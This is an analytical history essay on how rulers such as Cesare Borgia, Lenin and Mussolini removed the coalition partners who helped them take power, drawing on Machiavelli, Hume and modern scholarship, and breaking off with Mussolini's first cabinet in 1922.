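# How new rulers eliminate the allies who helped them to power

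## What does it mean to eliminate former allies after taking power?

People who take control of a state seldom do it alone, and many later remove the partners who helped. On 31 December 1502 Cesare Borgia, the son of Pope Alexander VI, met four captains at Senigallia, a town on Italy's Adriatic coast. Their soldiers had fought in his conquests before the captains rebelled and then made peace with him. He took all four prisoner that day, and his men strangled two that night and the other two in January. Florence had sent one of its officials, Niccolò Machiavelli, to Borgia during the revolt. In chapter 7 of *The Prince*, his handbook on government written about 1513, Machiavelli offered Borgia's career as an example for new rulers to imitate.

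### Allies, seizures of power, eliminations and purges

An *ally*, or coalition partner, is a party, an armed group, an institution or a person who had some power of their own and whose support helped a ruler to gain power or to hold it at first. Requiring independent power excludes servants such as Ramiro d'Orco, a harsh governor to whom Borgia gave full authority to bring order to the Romagna, the region he had conquered in north-eastern Italy. D'Orco succeeded, but people hated him for his methods, and Borgia had him executed and his body displayed in the square at Cesena. All of d'Orco's power came from Borgia, whereas the captains at Senigallia had their own soldiers and had used them to rout Borgia's men that autumn.

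A *seizure of power* is the whole process of going from sharing or lacking power to ruling without effective checks. It can start with a coup or a lawful appointment. Heads of state invited Mussolini in 1922 and Hitler in 1933 to take office. Both men began with ministers from other parties in their cabinets and needed more time to remove the remaining checks. A partner who joins such a cabinet can easily think the seizure is already complete.

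*Eliminating* an ally means removing them as an independent force. A ruler can do this by killing, imprisoning, exiling or dismissing the ally, or by dissolving the ally's party or forcing it to merge with another. A workable test is whether the former ally can still refuse the ruler something important without being punished.

A *purge* is a leader's removal of members of the ruling group. The political scientists Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, a study of elites in sixteen regimes, count execution, prison, exile and loss of office alone as purges. The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, an essay on a political-science blog, reports that some scholars think a purge matters only if it ends in jail or death. The wider sense fits the removal of allies better, since a dismissed minister loses his power whether or not he goes to prison.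 But Baturo and Olar warn that researchers may fail to distinguish purges from reshuffles, so a dismissal is good evidence of elimination only where the person had independent power to lose.

Purging and eliminating allies overlap, but they are not the same. A dictator who dismisses a fellow plotter does both. D'Orco's death was a purge, but he had never been an ally. A ruling party that dissolves its coalition partner eliminates an ally without purging its own members. Goldring and Matthews use the term "first-generation elites" for people who were in the inner circle when the regime began, and most of these are allies in the sense given above. They bargained for their offices while the ruler still needed them, filled those offices with their own people, and knew one another beforehand.

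### What allies bring, and what becomes of them

Rival parties in a coalition bring votes, or a following among people the ruler cannot reach. In 1917 the Left Socialist Revolutionaries brought support from Russia's peasants to Lenin's Bolsheviks, who were strongest among urban workers. Such partners have their own programmes and expect a share in governing.

The ruler's own armed followers supply force, as the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary wing, did for Hitler. These followers look the most loyal, but they have also shown that they are willing to overthrow a government. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023), a study of dictators who came to power through coups, gives this as a reason for a ruler to fear them.

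Another group of allies is the established elites, such as a king, a president, the generals or the old governing parties, who have the lawful authority that the newcomer lacks. They often help him into power because they hope to use him against somebody else. The Venetians helped to bring Louis XII of France into Italy in 1499 because they wanted half of Lombardy. Machiavelli writes in *The Prince* that, to secure two towns, they had made the king master of two-thirds of Italy. These categories of ally can overlap, as some of Borgia's captains were both soldiers in his pay and lords of towns.

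A ruler may destroy an ally, absorb it or keep it without power, and a single alliance can end in more than one of these ways. Borgia destroyed the captains, but he had begun to absorb their following well before that. He took into his service the Roman gentlemen attached to the Orsini (the family of two of the dead men) and to their rivals the Colonna, and gave them good pay and offices to suit their rank. Within months the old attachments were gone. According to *The Prince*, he turned the dead men's partisans into his friends after the killings. But in *Description of the Methods Adopted by the Duke Valentino*, an account of the affair that Machiavelli wrote some ten years earlier, killing the leaders did not by itself win over their men. The Orsini and Vitelli troops, quartered some miles away, guessed what had happened to their masters, held together and escaped through hostile country.

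Machiavelli uses Rome's treatment of its friends in Greece as an example of keeping allies without giving them power. The Aetolians had brought the Romans in, and Rome stayed on good terms with them and with the Achaeans but never let either grow stronger. The satellite parties of the twentieth century were similar. They kept their names and some seats in parliament but took instructions from the ruling party. Keeping allies in this way lets a ruler continue to present the government as a coalition. It is also the least final of the outcomes. Mussolini left the king on the throne, and in 1943 the king dismissed him.

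### One partner at a time

Elimination is *sequential* when the partners fall at different times, and those still standing often help to remove the others. Goldring and Matthews describe an example from Iraq after the coup of July 1968. Of the three leading plotters, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr became president and prime minister, Salih Ammash took the interior ministry and Hardan al-Tikriti took defence. Ammash and al-Tikriti held coercive offices, the posts that command police, secret police and army. Over the next two years Saddam Hussein, another member of the ruling council, fell out with al-Tikriti and convinced al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was plotting a coup. Al-Bakr stripped al-Tikriti of his posts and exiled him, and a year later an assassin killed him in Kuwait. Then al-Bakr sent Ammash abroad as an ambassador. In 1979 Hussein replaced al-Bakr.

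"Salami tactics", a phrase usually credited to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, means removing allies a few at a time, so that no single removal is large enough to unite the rest in resistance.

### Why an ally cannot rely on the ruler's promise

An ally who sees the danger could ask for a guarantee, but guarantees have a weakness that the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume illustrated when explaining why people need promises. Two neighbours have crops that ripen a day apart, and each harvest takes two people. Both gain if each helps the other. But once the neighbour with the later crop has helped, the other has no reason to return the help, as Pomona College's *Hume on Promises* (2023) sets out the case. The neighbour with the later crop expects this and doesn't help, so each brings in what he can alone. Hume did not think gratitude would be enough, calling it a "slender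 security", a phrase that Mattey highlights in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*.

This is a *commitment problem*. A promise would benefit both sides, but the person relying on it does not believe it, because the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. The problem can arise even if the neighbour with the early crop fully intends to keep his promise when he makes it.

Villagers have a reason to keep their promises, because a man who breaks his word will find that nobody trusts him next year, when he needs help again. Hume saw that this works less well in a large society, where most people never hear of the broken promise, so he also relied on education and a sense of duty. In a seizure of power, the ally helps first and the ruler rewards him afterwards, and the ruler may never need that ally's help again. The economist Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem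 and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that once a ruler has beaten his rivals, he may be able to enjoy power without such broad support, and is tempted to ignore what he owes his supporters. They can rely on his promises only to the extent that they can still hurt him for breaking them. This is a problem for the ruler too, since people who expect him to break his promises have little reason to fight for him.

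### The peace before Senigallia

In the autumn of 1502, as Borgia prepared to attack Bologna, his captains met at Magione, near Perugia, because they feared he would destroy them once he had taken the city. By Machiavelli's account, their revolt came close to succeeding. Urbino rebelled, Borgia's soldiers defected, and he was left at Imola nearly disarmed. But the Florentines, who hated the Orsini and the Vitelli, refused to join the rebels and sent Machiavelli to offer Borgia help. To gain time while he hired cavalry and waited for five hundred French lancers, Borgia told the captains that he wanted only the title of prince and that they could have the principality.

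Under the peace that followed, Borgia paid the captains four thousand ducats, confirmed their old contracts and agreed that they would not have to meet him in person unless they wished. They returned Urbino and promised to serve him and to make no war or alliance without his permission. The clause about meetings was their one real protection, since Borgia could not arrest men who stayed away, but they gave it up within weeks. They had taken the town of Senigallia for him, but the commander of its fortress would surrender only to Borgia himself, so they asked him to come. He sent most of his French troops home to calm the captains and told them that people would doubt the reconciliation if they did not wait for him.

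Vitellozzo Vitelli held out longest because his brother's death had taught him not to offend a prince and then trust him. Borgia won over Pagolo Orsini, another of the four captains, with gifts and promises, and Orsini persuaded Vitelli. The captains moved most of their men to castles about six miles away to make room for Borgia's army, and Borgia then marched in with more than two thousand cavalry and ten thousand infantry. He kept Pagolo and the other Orsini captain alive until he heard that the pope had seized their kinsman, the cardinal, in Rome. Borgia's men strangled them on 18 January 1503.

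Machiavelli was well placed to follow these events, but less well placed to know what Borgia intended during the talks. Even in his account, the captains rebelled first, because they feared Borgia would eliminate them, so this was not simply a betrayal of faithful allies. The revolt gave Borgia both a motive and an excuse to eliminate them, and he had grounds for thinking they would rebel again.

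### Machiavelli's rule and his advice

In chapter 3 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli gives a general rule that he says never or rarely fails: "he who is the cause of another becoming powerful is ruined". His evidence is Louis XII, who helped Pope Alexander take the Romagna and let Spain into Naples, then lost his own position in Italy as both grew stronger. Machiavelli argues that one person can raise another to power only by cleverness or force, and that whoever has been raised distrusts both. Hume's neighbour has a different motive, since he defaults because he has nothing more to gain. Both motives give a ruler more reason to turn on an ally who helped a great deal, because that ally is owed a great deal and has also proved very able.

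The rule does not always hold. In the same chapter, the Achaeans remain Rome's friends but lose their prospects of growth, and Louis loses Lombardy but keeps France. Machiavelli also observes that a new prince cannot satisfy the people who put him in power as they expected, yet feels too bound to them to take strong measures against them. After a rebellion he is no longer reluctant, because he can punish the guilty and remove suspects along with them. In Iraq, an alleged plot provided the same opportunity.

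Chapter 8 of *The Prince* advises a usurper to work out all the injuries he needs to inflict and do them at one stroke, then hand out benefits little by little. If he spreads the injuries over time, he must always keep the knife in his hand, and his subjects can never feel safe with him. The model is Agathocles of Syracuse, whose soldiers killed all the city's senators and its richest citizens in one morning. Oliverotto da Fermo, one of the four who died at Senigallia, had used the same method a year earlier to take the town of Fermo. He gave a banquet for its leading men, including the uncle who had brought him up, and had soldiers kill them after dinner.

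This advice conflicts with the step-by-step method. A ruler who removes his partners one by one commits a new injury each time and warns those who remain. But Agathocles had the soldiers he needed and all his victims in one place, and few new rulers have both. Borgia at Imola could not have struck anybody. A ruler whose army or majority still depends on some of his partners has to begin with those he can spare, and accept the risk that the others will realize they may be next. He can also change methods when he is strong enough. Borgia broke the Colonna first, then bought the loyalty of both families' gentlemen, and only then dealt with the captains all at once.

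In four twentieth-century seizures of power, the break came between a few months and about four years after the partners entered government.

| Ruler | Allies | Alliance | Break | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenin and the Bolsheviks | Left Socialist Revolutionaries | December 1917 | March to July 1918 | Destroyed as a party; some members absorbed |
| Mussolini | Liberals and other governing parties; the king | October 1922 | January 1925 to November 1926 | Parties dissolved; king kept on the throne |
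| Hitler | Conservatives | January 1933 | June 1933 to June 1934 | Party dissolved; some critics killed, others kept in posts without influence |
| Hitler | The SA | 1921; in power from January 1933 | 30 June 1934 | Leaders killed; organisation kept without power |
| Rákosi and the Hungarian communists | Smallholders, Social Democrats, National Peasants | December 1944 | 1947 to 1948 | Smallholders and National Peasants reduced to satellites; Social Democrats absorbed by merger |

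## How did the alliance of the Bolsheviks and the Left Socialist Revolutionaries end?

The Left Socialist Revolutionaries, or Left SRs, governed Soviet Russia with Lenin's Bolsheviks from December 1917 to March 1918. That July they killed the German ambassador, and the Bolsheviks arrested their leaders and drove the party out of office across the country.

The Left SRs came from the Socialist Revolutionary Party (the SRs), which had the largest following among Russia's peasants. Like earlier Russian Populists, the SRs hoped to build socialism on the village commune. In 1917 their leaders joined the Provisional Government, which had replaced the tsar, and helped keep Russia in the First World War while land reform was delayed. The party's left wing wanted to make peace and give the landowners' estates to the peasants immediately.

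On 25 October 1917 the Bolsheviks overthrew the Provisional Government in the name of the soviets, the elected councils of workers, soldiers and peasants. (Dates before February 1918 follow Russia's old calendar, thirteen days behind the Western one.) The Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs) walked out of the national congress of soviets in protest, except for their left wing, which stayed and founded its own party in November. According to *The Tragedy of the Russian Revolution* (Cinnella, 1997), most of the SRs' intellectuals and clerical workers remained in the old party, while almost all the sailors and many soldiers and workers followed the left. The new party's best-known leader was Maria Spiridonova, who had spent eleven years in prison for shooting a tsarist official.

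The Left SR party disapproved of the October coup, but some of its members had helped to carry it out. Leontiev (2017) points out in *The October Revolution's Other Party* that one of them, the army paramedic Pavel Lazimir, chaired the Military Revolutionary Committee that organised the coup in Petrograd, the capital.

### What each side needed

The Bolsheviks had almost no organisation in the villages, where most Russians lived. At the start of 1918 they had 207 rural branches with 4,122 peasant members, covering only 3 to 4 per cent of rural districts. The leaders of the national peasant soviet were openly hostile to them. Lenin had copied the SRs' land programme into a decree the day after the coup, but most peasants heard of it late and took it as permission to seize whatever they could. He needed people with the villages' trust to turn the decree into an orderly reform.

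The Left SRs also gave Lenin a claim to speak for the peasants. In November they won control of an emergency peasant congress in Petrograd, which then recognised his government. The historian Oliver Radkey called this congress a "fig leaf" for a regime of workers and soldiers. Cinnella thinks the Bolsheviks would quickly have lost power without their new allies.

The Left SRs wanted the land reform and, at first, a government of all the socialist parties. The railway union wanted such a government too, and threatened to stop the trains. Hardliners among both the Bolsheviks and the SRs wrecked the talks, and the Left SRs settled for a coalition with the Bolsheviks alone. Isaac Steinberg, who became commissar of justice, writes in his memoir *The Workshop Of The Revolution* (1953) that the Left SRs knew how much they differed from the Bolsheviks, and joined partly to prevent one-party rule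 from inside the government.

### The terms of the coalition

The Left SRs asked for guarantees before they would enter the cabinet, the Council of People's Commissars. The two parties first added deputies from the peasant congress to the Central Executive Committee of the soviets, the nearest thing to a parliament. Then, on 17 November, they adopted rules that made the cabinet "entirely responsible" to this committee. The committee had to approve all laws and major orders, each commissar had to report to it every week, and the government had to answer its questions immediately. Boris Kamkov, a Left SR leader, called this an "immense victory".

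Under an exception in the rules, the cabinet could take emergency measures against enemies of the revolution at once and answer for them later. On 28 November it ordered the arrest of the leaders of the Kadets, Russia's main liberal party, as "enemies of the people", and went to the executive only afterwards. Steinberg opposed the decree there on 1 December. He argued that the government should try individual Kadets for particular crimes, and warned that a party which outlawed the liberals would probably do the same to others later. Trotsky, Lenin's closest colleague, replied that the Left SRs had to be dragged to the revolution by a rope. The executive approved the decree by 150 votes to 98.

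The Left SRs had already seen that their main guarantee depended on a body in which the Bolsheviks could outvote them, but they still entered the cabinet. One of them had held the agriculture ministry since November, and most of the others took office on 12 December. Steinberg counts seven Left SR commissars to eleven Bolsheviks. Other counts range from three, in Siegelbaum's *Destruction of the Non-Bolshevik Left*, to eight, in The Insider's *One hundred years before Prigozhin*, a popular history of the July fighting. Leontiev lists their departments as agriculture, justice, posts and telegraphs, local self-government, and the property of the republic. Two more had no department of their own but worked in the interior and military ministries and could vote in cabinet.

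The Bolsheviks kept control of the police and the army. On 7 December, five days before most of the new ministers took their seats, the cabinet created the Cheka, a political police force, under the Bolshevik Felix Dzerzhinsky. The Left SR Vyacheslav Aleksandrovich became his deputy, and another Left SR later commanded the Cheka's combat detachment in Moscow. This gave the Left SRs some armed men of their own.

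### What the Left SRs could influence

The Left SRs had most success with land. A Soviet law of January 1918 abolished private ownership of land without compensation and gave its use to those who worked it. Local soviets were to divide the land by a Populist formula that took account of how many people in a family could work and how many it had to feed. Many Bolsheviks disliked the law, and Lenin had to persuade them to accept it. Left SRs ran the agriculture ministry and the new national land council, and Spiridonova headed the peasant section of the Soviet executive, which sent organisers and pamphlets to the villages. That spring the peasants redistributed a vast amount of land, mostly peacefully. But Spiridonova complained of endless disputes over Bolshevik amendments that she thought would turn the reform into state ownership.

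The historian Lara Douds studied the cabinet's daily work in the Russian archives and found that the Left SRs had some influence on it through formal and informal channels, according to the University of York's *New article* (2017), a notice of her research. In a passage from her book quoted in Workers' Liberty's *How Bolsheviks governed* (2020), she also argues that the cabinet, rather than the Bolshevik party's central committee, was the effective government in these months. If she is right, the Left SRs' ministries were real positions of power.

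Steinberg's struggle with the Cheka gives a more mixed picture. In January 1918 the garrison of a Petrograd fortress voted to deny its political prisoners visits and food parcels. Steinberg went to Lenin, who readily signed a joint letter asking the soldiers to reconsider, and they gave way. About two months later, Dzerzhinsky's men found a revolver in the cell of an officer named Rutkovsky, and Dzerzhinsky decided to have him shot. Steinberg sent his deputy to the prison with written authority to use force against the Cheka if necessary. Then he and Prosh Proshyan, the Left SR commissar for posts, called Lenin out of a meeting of the Bolshevik central committee. As Steinberg tells it, Lenin was furious that they had taken him from "serious business" for a trifle, and refused to help. Rutkovsky survived because the Cheka's governing council had to confirm the execution and Aleksandrovich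 refused to vote for it.

Steinberg wrote this some 35 years later and casts himself as the hero, but it fits what he told his party in April 1918, that he had never held "real power" as a minister. An appeal to Lenin worked only when Lenin already agreed, while Aleksandrovich's vote inside the Cheka could stop an execution even if Lenin disagreed. The party kept that vote after its ministers resigned.

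### Closing the Constituent Assembly

In November 1917 Russians had elected a Constituent Assembly to write a constitution. The SRs won the most seats and the Bolsheviks about a quarter of the vote. The Left SRs at first defended the assembly's right to meet, but by 22 December they had changed their minds. Proshyan told the Soviet executive that their earlier defence had been sincere, but that the assembly was claiming full power for itself and would block the social revolution that the soviets were leading. The party also had few seats to lose, because the SRs had drawn up their candidate lists before the split. The assembly met on 5 January 1918, and the government closed it after a single sitting, with Left SR support.

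This was a serious mistake for a party that had joined the government to prevent one-party rule. The assembly was the only national body in which the Bolsheviks were clearly a minority. Without it, the Left SRs could outvote the Bolsheviks only in the soviets, where Bolshevik officials had a large say in which delegates counted. The Left SRs had also helped destroy the position of the old SRs, who might have been useful allies later. Cinnella finds that for the next two months the Left SRs' newspaper commented on events in much the same tone as the Bolsheviks' *Pravda*.

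### The peace treaty and the resignations

Both parties had promised peace, but Germany would grant it only on very harsh terms. When the talks broke down in February 1918, the German army advanced and met little resistance. Under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, signed on 3 March, Russia gave up Ukraine, Poland, the Baltic provinces and other territory. Lenin thought the regime would not survive if it refused the terms. The Left SRs, like a large faction of Lenin's own party, wanted to fight on as partisans and hoped that revolution would soon break out in Germany. After a congress of soviets ratified the treaty in mid-March, the Left SR commissars resigned.

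The Left SRs chose to leave the government over the peace treaty. Douds stresses this in her book, according to Sheila Fitzpatrick's review of it ("Inside Lenin's Government", *Times Higher Education*, 2018). She disagrees with the many historians who have thought the coalition doomed from the start because Lenin could not share power. Many Left SRs thought the resignation was a blunder. At their congress in April, Spiridonova called leaving the agriculture ministry in the middle of the land reform a "most grievous crime". A delegate from Smolensk reported that people there supported the peace and could not understand why the party had resigned. The congress approved the decision but left open a return to the cabinet, and told members to keep their posts below cabinet level.

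The Left SRs could no longer vote on policy in the cabinet, but they still had members in the Cheka and the army, who could do the government serious harm. They had also already given the Bolsheviks much of what they had to offer, since the land law was in force and soviets governed the countryside. Even so, not all Bolsheviks wanted to be rid of them. In some provinces where the Bolsheviks had a majority, they still gave the Left SRs an equal share of posts to keep the alliance going.

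### Grain, and the Fifth Congress of Soviets

By late spring the cities were short of food, and the government sent armed squads of workers to take grain from the villages. On 9 June the Left SR leadership forbade its members to take part in requisitioning outside the control of local soviets. Two days later the government ordered the village poor to form committees to help the squads. Lenin expected poor peasants to turn on the richer ones, the kulaks. But the redistribution of land had just made the villages more equal, and the squads and committees mainly united the peasants against the government.

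This made the Left SRs very popular. At the end of June, a delegate from Voronezh province told the party's congress that the peasants there supported the soviets but distrusted the Bolsheviks. He predicted that with patient work the Left SRs could win the countryside in two or three months. Meanwhile, the Bolsheviks were removing their other socialist rivals. On 14 June the Soviet executive expelled the old SRs and the Mensheviks (moderate Marxists) and told local soviets to do the same. The Left SRs had no means of stopping this decision, though Spiridonova later wrote that they had fought it.

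The Left SR leaders were more interested in Germany. On 24 June their central committee resolved to organise attacks on prominent "representatives of German imperialism". They planned to ask the Fifth Congress of Soviets to cancel the treaty first, and to go ahead with the attacks if it refused. The congress opened in Moscow on 4 July with 773 Bolshevik delegates and 353 Left SRs, so the demand had no chance. The Insider says that the Bolsheviks got their majority by manipulating how many delegates each soviet could send. The Left SRs suspected fraud at the time, and the historian Alexander Rabinowitch, in *The Bolsheviks in Power* (2007), also found evidence that the Bolsheviks had inflated their numbers. If so, the Bolsheviks may have cheated the Left SRs of a lawful chance to change the policy, although the Left SRs had made the decision to kill ten days before the congress opened.

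### 6 and 7 July 1918

On 6 July two Left SRs, Yakov Blumkin and Nikolai Andreyev, went to the German embassy with forged Cheka papers and killed the ambassador, Count Wilhelm von Mirbach. Blumkin worked for the Cheka, and Aleksandrovich had supplied the official seals. Dzerzhinsky went to look for the killers at the headquarters of the Cheka's combat detachment, whose commander, the Left SR Dmitry Popov, took him prisoner. The Bolsheviks then arrested the whole Left SR delegation at the congress, including Spiridonova, who had gone there to defend the killing. Popov's men occupied the telegraph office, the telephone exchange and the central post office, and sent out messages that the Russian people were free of Mirbach.

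After that the Left Socialist Revolutionaries did almost nothing. Popov had about 1,000 infantry, some artillery and four armoured cars. His headquarters was about a kilometre from the Kremlin, where 925 Latvian riflemen guarded the government. Most of Moscow's garrison of 20,000 declared itself neutral. Joachim Vatsetis, who commanded the Latvian troops, later wrote that the Bolsheviks probably could not have held the Kremlin against an attack, though he had reason to exaggerate the danger he had saved them from. Lenin distrusted Vatsetis so much that on 7 July he checked every two hours that he had not changed sides. The Germans wanted the Bolsheviks to win because no other party would keep the treaty, and their embassy reportedly paid in gold to get the Latvians to fight.

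By the morning of 7 July Vatsetis had collected about 3,000 men. They made no progress for seven hours, until his gunners got a field gun into position and hit the building where the Left SR leaders were meeting. The leaders fled, and by two in the afternoon the fighting was over. Steinberg writes that the Bolsheviks shot thirteen Left SRs, headed by Aleksandrovich.

Soon after the revolt, the Left SR commander of the Red Army's eastern front, Mikhail Muravyov, also rebelled. On 10 July he called for war on both Germany and the Bolsheviks. He died the next day when Bolsheviks tried to arrest him.

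During the rest of the month the Bolsheviks removed the Left SRs from soviets all over Russia. They dismissed Left SR deputies who were in a minority, and where the Left SRs had a majority they dissolved the soviet by force and installed a more reliable one. Some deputies kept their seats by denouncing the Moscow events, occasionally in writing. A Left SR from Vladimir reported that the Bolsheviks there had told the few members still at work that they would be tolerated for the moment and removed later.

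### What became of the party and its leaders

In August Lenin also made the Left SRs an apparent concession. He and his food commissar telegraphed the provincial soviets that the committees of the village poor were never meant to fight the "middle peasants", who were neither rich nor poor. Cinnella finds that the telegram changed nothing in the villages but divided the Left SRs. This division deprived the party of its one popular cause. At its last congress, in October, 30 delegates were willing to work with the committees under certain conditions, 24 had no objection, and only 12 refused.

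Left Socialist Revolutionaries who condemned the killing of Mirbach founded two parties in September 1918. The Narodnik (Populist) Communists merged into the Bolshevik party two months later, and the Revolutionary Communists did so in 1920. Others joined the Bolsheviks individually, including Andrei Kolegayev, the former commissar of agriculture, who joined in 1918. Stalin's police shot him in 1937, when Stalin was also killing many of Lenin's old colleagues, and shot Kamkov the following year. Blumkin was pardoned in 1919 and returned to the Cheka, but the secret police shot him in 1929 for contacts with the exiled Trotsky. Steinberg had left Russia in 1923.

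Spiridonova took full responsibility for Mirbach's death. From her cell in the Kremlin she wrote an open letter accusing the Bolsheviks of betraying the soviets, and refused to recognise their right to try her. They released her in December 1918 and arrested her again in February 1919. Less than two months later a guard helped her escape. The police caught her again in 1920, and she spent most of her remaining life in prison or internal exile. On 11 September 1941, as the German army advanced on Orel, Stalin's police took her from the town's prison and shot her and more than 150 other prisoners in a nearby forest.

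### A coup, a protest or a provocation?

Historians still disagree about what the Left SRs were trying to do in July 1918. Soviet historians followed the Bolshevik leaders in calling the events an attempt to overthrow the government. The editors' note to Lenin's order to hunt down the killers describes the assassination as the start of a "counter-revolutionary revolt". Cambridge University Library's exhibition page *6 July* takes a similar view, stating that the Left SRs expected the killing to set off events that would remove the Bolsheviks. The seizure of Dzerzhinsky and the telegraph office supports this reading. So does Steinberg's proposal "to go for power", as reported by The Insider, although his memoir denies that the party intended a revolt.

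Rabinowitch and Cinnella argue instead that the Left SRs wanted to wreck the peace treaty and bring the Bolsheviks back into a revolutionary war, preferably as partners. The resolution of 24 June named only German targets. A few days later Spiridonova told the party congress that the party's main struggle was against capitalism and German imperialism, not the Bolsheviks, though she warned that a bitter conflict with them might follow. In October Vladimir Karelin, another leader, told the party that the central committee had approved the assassination with one vote against, and that nobody had expected the Bolsheviks to defend Germany as they did. Karelin was explaining a disaster to the people who had suffered from it, so he had a motive to make the plan look innocent. The Left SRs' conduct on 6 July is better evidence, because people planning to take power would hardly have sent their best-known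 leader into a hall full of Bolsheviks, or waited all night a kilometre from a weakly defended Kremlin.

Yuri Felshtinsky, a Russian historian who emigrated to the United States, holds a third view. He suspects that the Bolsheviks provoked or aided the assassination to get rid of a dangerous rival. This is worth considering because Blumkin worked for the Cheka and later returned to it, and because the Bolsheviks gained from the killing. Cinnella rejects the theory because the minutes of the October congress show that the Left SR leadership made the decision by itself. The minutes do not rule out that some Bolshevik heard of the plan and let it proceed. But Mirbach's death could easily have brought the German army to Moscow, and a government that expected the attack would probably have prepared for it, whereas Lenin had hardly any troops he could trust that night.

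The second view fits the evidence best, but the Left SRs were still dangerous. They tried to force the government into a war it had decided against, used its own police to do it, and held the head of the police hostage. Almost any government would have arrested the people responsible.

### How far the Left SRs destroyed themselves

The Left SRs gave up their ministries voluntarily and then attacked the peace with Germany, on which Lenin believed his survival depended. Most peasants disagreed with them about the peace, at a time when their opposition to grain requisitions was winning them support in the villages. Until July they could defy the Bolsheviks on important matters without being punished. They had voted against the treaty, left the cabinet and opposed the requisitions, yet they still held posts in the Cheka. The resignations in March ended the coalition, but the party remained an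 independent force for nearly four more months.

The Bolsheviks then went far beyond punishing a murder. Most of the local deputies they expelled had known nothing of the plot, which fits Machiavelli's observation that rebellions bring down suspects along with the guilty. It is harder to show that the Bolsheviks had planned this. Douds, in *Inside Lenin's Government*, argues that they tried at first to build a soviet government wider than their own party, and that civil war and economic collapse pushed them towards dictatorship.

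The Bolsheviks' treatment of the other socialists suggests that the Left SRs would have lasted only a few years longer had they been patient. The Mensheviks, who had not killed an ambassador as the Left SRs had, were still sending delegates to soviet congresses as late as 1920. Siegelbaum describes how the government ended the Menshevik party and the old SRs early in 1921 by imprisoning or exiling their leading members, without any formal decree.

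## What became of the Italian liberals and the king who let Mussolini govern?

The liberals who had governed Italy since its unification in 1861 took Benito Mussolini's Fascists into an electoral alliance in 1921 and voted him into power in 1922. By November 1926 he had dissolved their parties and every other party except his own. King Victor Emmanuel III, who had appointed him, kept the throne, and in July 1943 he dismissed Mussolini and had him arrested.

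The liberals were local notables who never formed a single party but gathered around leaders such as Giovanni Giolitti, prime minister five times between 1892 and 1921, and the more conservative Antonio Salandra. Many treated their constituencies almost as private property. That worked until parliament gave nearly all men the vote in 1912 and adopted proportional representation in 1919. In the election that followed, two parties with mass memberships, the Socialist Party and the Popular Party (Popolari), won about half the seats in the Chamber of Deputies. The Catholic priest Luigi Sturzo had founded the Popular Party that January.

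### Why Giolitti allied with the Fascists

The liberals were afraid of the Socialists, most of whom wanted a revolution and refused to join any government. In March 1920 the Socialist deputy Claudio Treves told the liberals in parliament that they could no longer impose their order and that the Socialists could not yet impose theirs. Cerasi's study of why liberals misread Fascist violence, *Il realismo impossibile* (2022), finds the same sense of crisis among Catholics, Nationalists and liberals.

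That autumn the Socialists won 2,022 town councils, about a quarter of the total. Councils could raise taxes and run public services, so property owners had reason to worry. On 21 November Fascist squads stormed the town hall in Bologna as the new Socialist council took office, and within a few months squads had forced more than 500 local officials nationwide to resign. Adinolfi (2025) finds in *The Rise of Mass Parties, Liberal Italy, and the Fascist Dawn (1919–1924)* that many liberals blamed the Socialists for creating the hatred behind this violence. They wanted a return to legality, yet thought the Fascists were the best people to bring it about.

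Giolitti called an election for May 1921 and let the Fascists run with liberals and Nationalists on joint lists, the National Blocs. He had spent his career drawing challengers into the liberal state. Zanone, in *Giolittismo*, writes that Giolitti always aimed to bring wider classes into political life. Earlier prime ministers had long won over opposition deputies with offices and favours, a practice called *trasformismo*. Di Scala (2020), in *Giolitti, Giovanni*, explains that Giolitti relied on his experience with the socialists and thought a share of power would make the Fascists responsible too. German conservatives later made a similar calculation about Hitler.

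The comparison with the socialists was poor. Before the war, Giolitti had dealt with reformers who wanted laws and votes, which he could give them. The Fascists had armed squads and could keep using them after they won seats in parliament.

The Blocs won only 19 per cent of the vote. The Socialists and the new Communist Party together still had 29 per cent, down from the Socialists' 32 per cent in 1919. But about 35 Fascists entered the chamber, and on many lists they won more personal votes than the liberals. Mussolini's personal vote in Milan rose from 4,657 in 1919 to 69,248. Within weeks the Blocs broke up, and in July he announced that his deputies would not support the next government.

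### The king refuses martial law

On the night of 27 October 1922, Fascist squads began seizing public buildings in northern and central Italy, while others gathered outside Rome. The liberal prime minister, Luigi Facta, had already told the king he was resigning. Early the next morning his ministers unanimously approved a state of siege, which would have let the army stop the squads, but the king refused to sign the decree.

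The king's motives are still disputed. He may have wanted to avoid bloodshed, doubted that the army would fire on Fascists, or feared that his cousin the Duke of Aosta, who was friendly with the Fascists, would replace him. Regular troops with artillery held Rome and the Fascist squads were badly armed, so the army could probably have stopped them if it had obeyed orders.

Adinolfi places the king's refusal in the context of the bargaining over a new government. Politicians already assumed that the Fascists would join the next cabinet, but had not settled who would lead it. The king first chose Salandra, who gave up on 29 October. The newspaper *Corriere della Sera* reported that some deputies from Lombardy had telegraphed Salandra to say Mussolini would be preferable, and that the confederations of industry and agriculture were leaning the same way. Mussolini came from Milan by train, and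 the squads paraded through Rome on 31 October, after his appointment. The king's refusal still mattered to the bargaining, because without the army the liberals had nothing to threaten Mussolini with.

### The first cabinet

Unlike the Left SRs, who had spent weeks negotiating guarantees with Lenin, Mussolini's partners seem to have asked for very little. UPI (1922), the American news agency, reported that Mussolini offered one astonished politician the ministry of posts, thanked him when he accepted, and turned away.

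Fourteen men took office, including Mussolini and three other Fascists, who held the ministries of finance, justice and the provinces recovered in the war. The Popolari had two ministers, the Nationalists one, and various liberal and democratic groups four. The philosopher Giovanni Gentile became minister of education, while General Armando Diaz and Admiral Paolo Thaon di Revel took the army and navy. The Fascists were a minority of the ministers, but UPI, which also counted under-secretaries, found 15 Fascists, six Popolari, three Nationalists and three Social Democrats, and called the government overwhelmingly Fascist. Adinolfi credits the Fascists with nine ministries, or 41 per cent, which implies about 22 posts, more than the cabinet had on its first day. Mussolini was prime minister, foreign minister and minister of the interior, and the interior ministry gave him control of the police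 and the prefects, who represented the government in each province.

On 16 November Mussolini told the deputies that he could have turned their hall into a camp for his squads. The next day the chamber voted confidence in his government by 306 to 116, with seven abstentions. Since the Fascists had only about 35 deputies, nearly nine-tenths of the votes in favour came from the Popolari, the Nationalists and the liberals. The parties on the left voted against.

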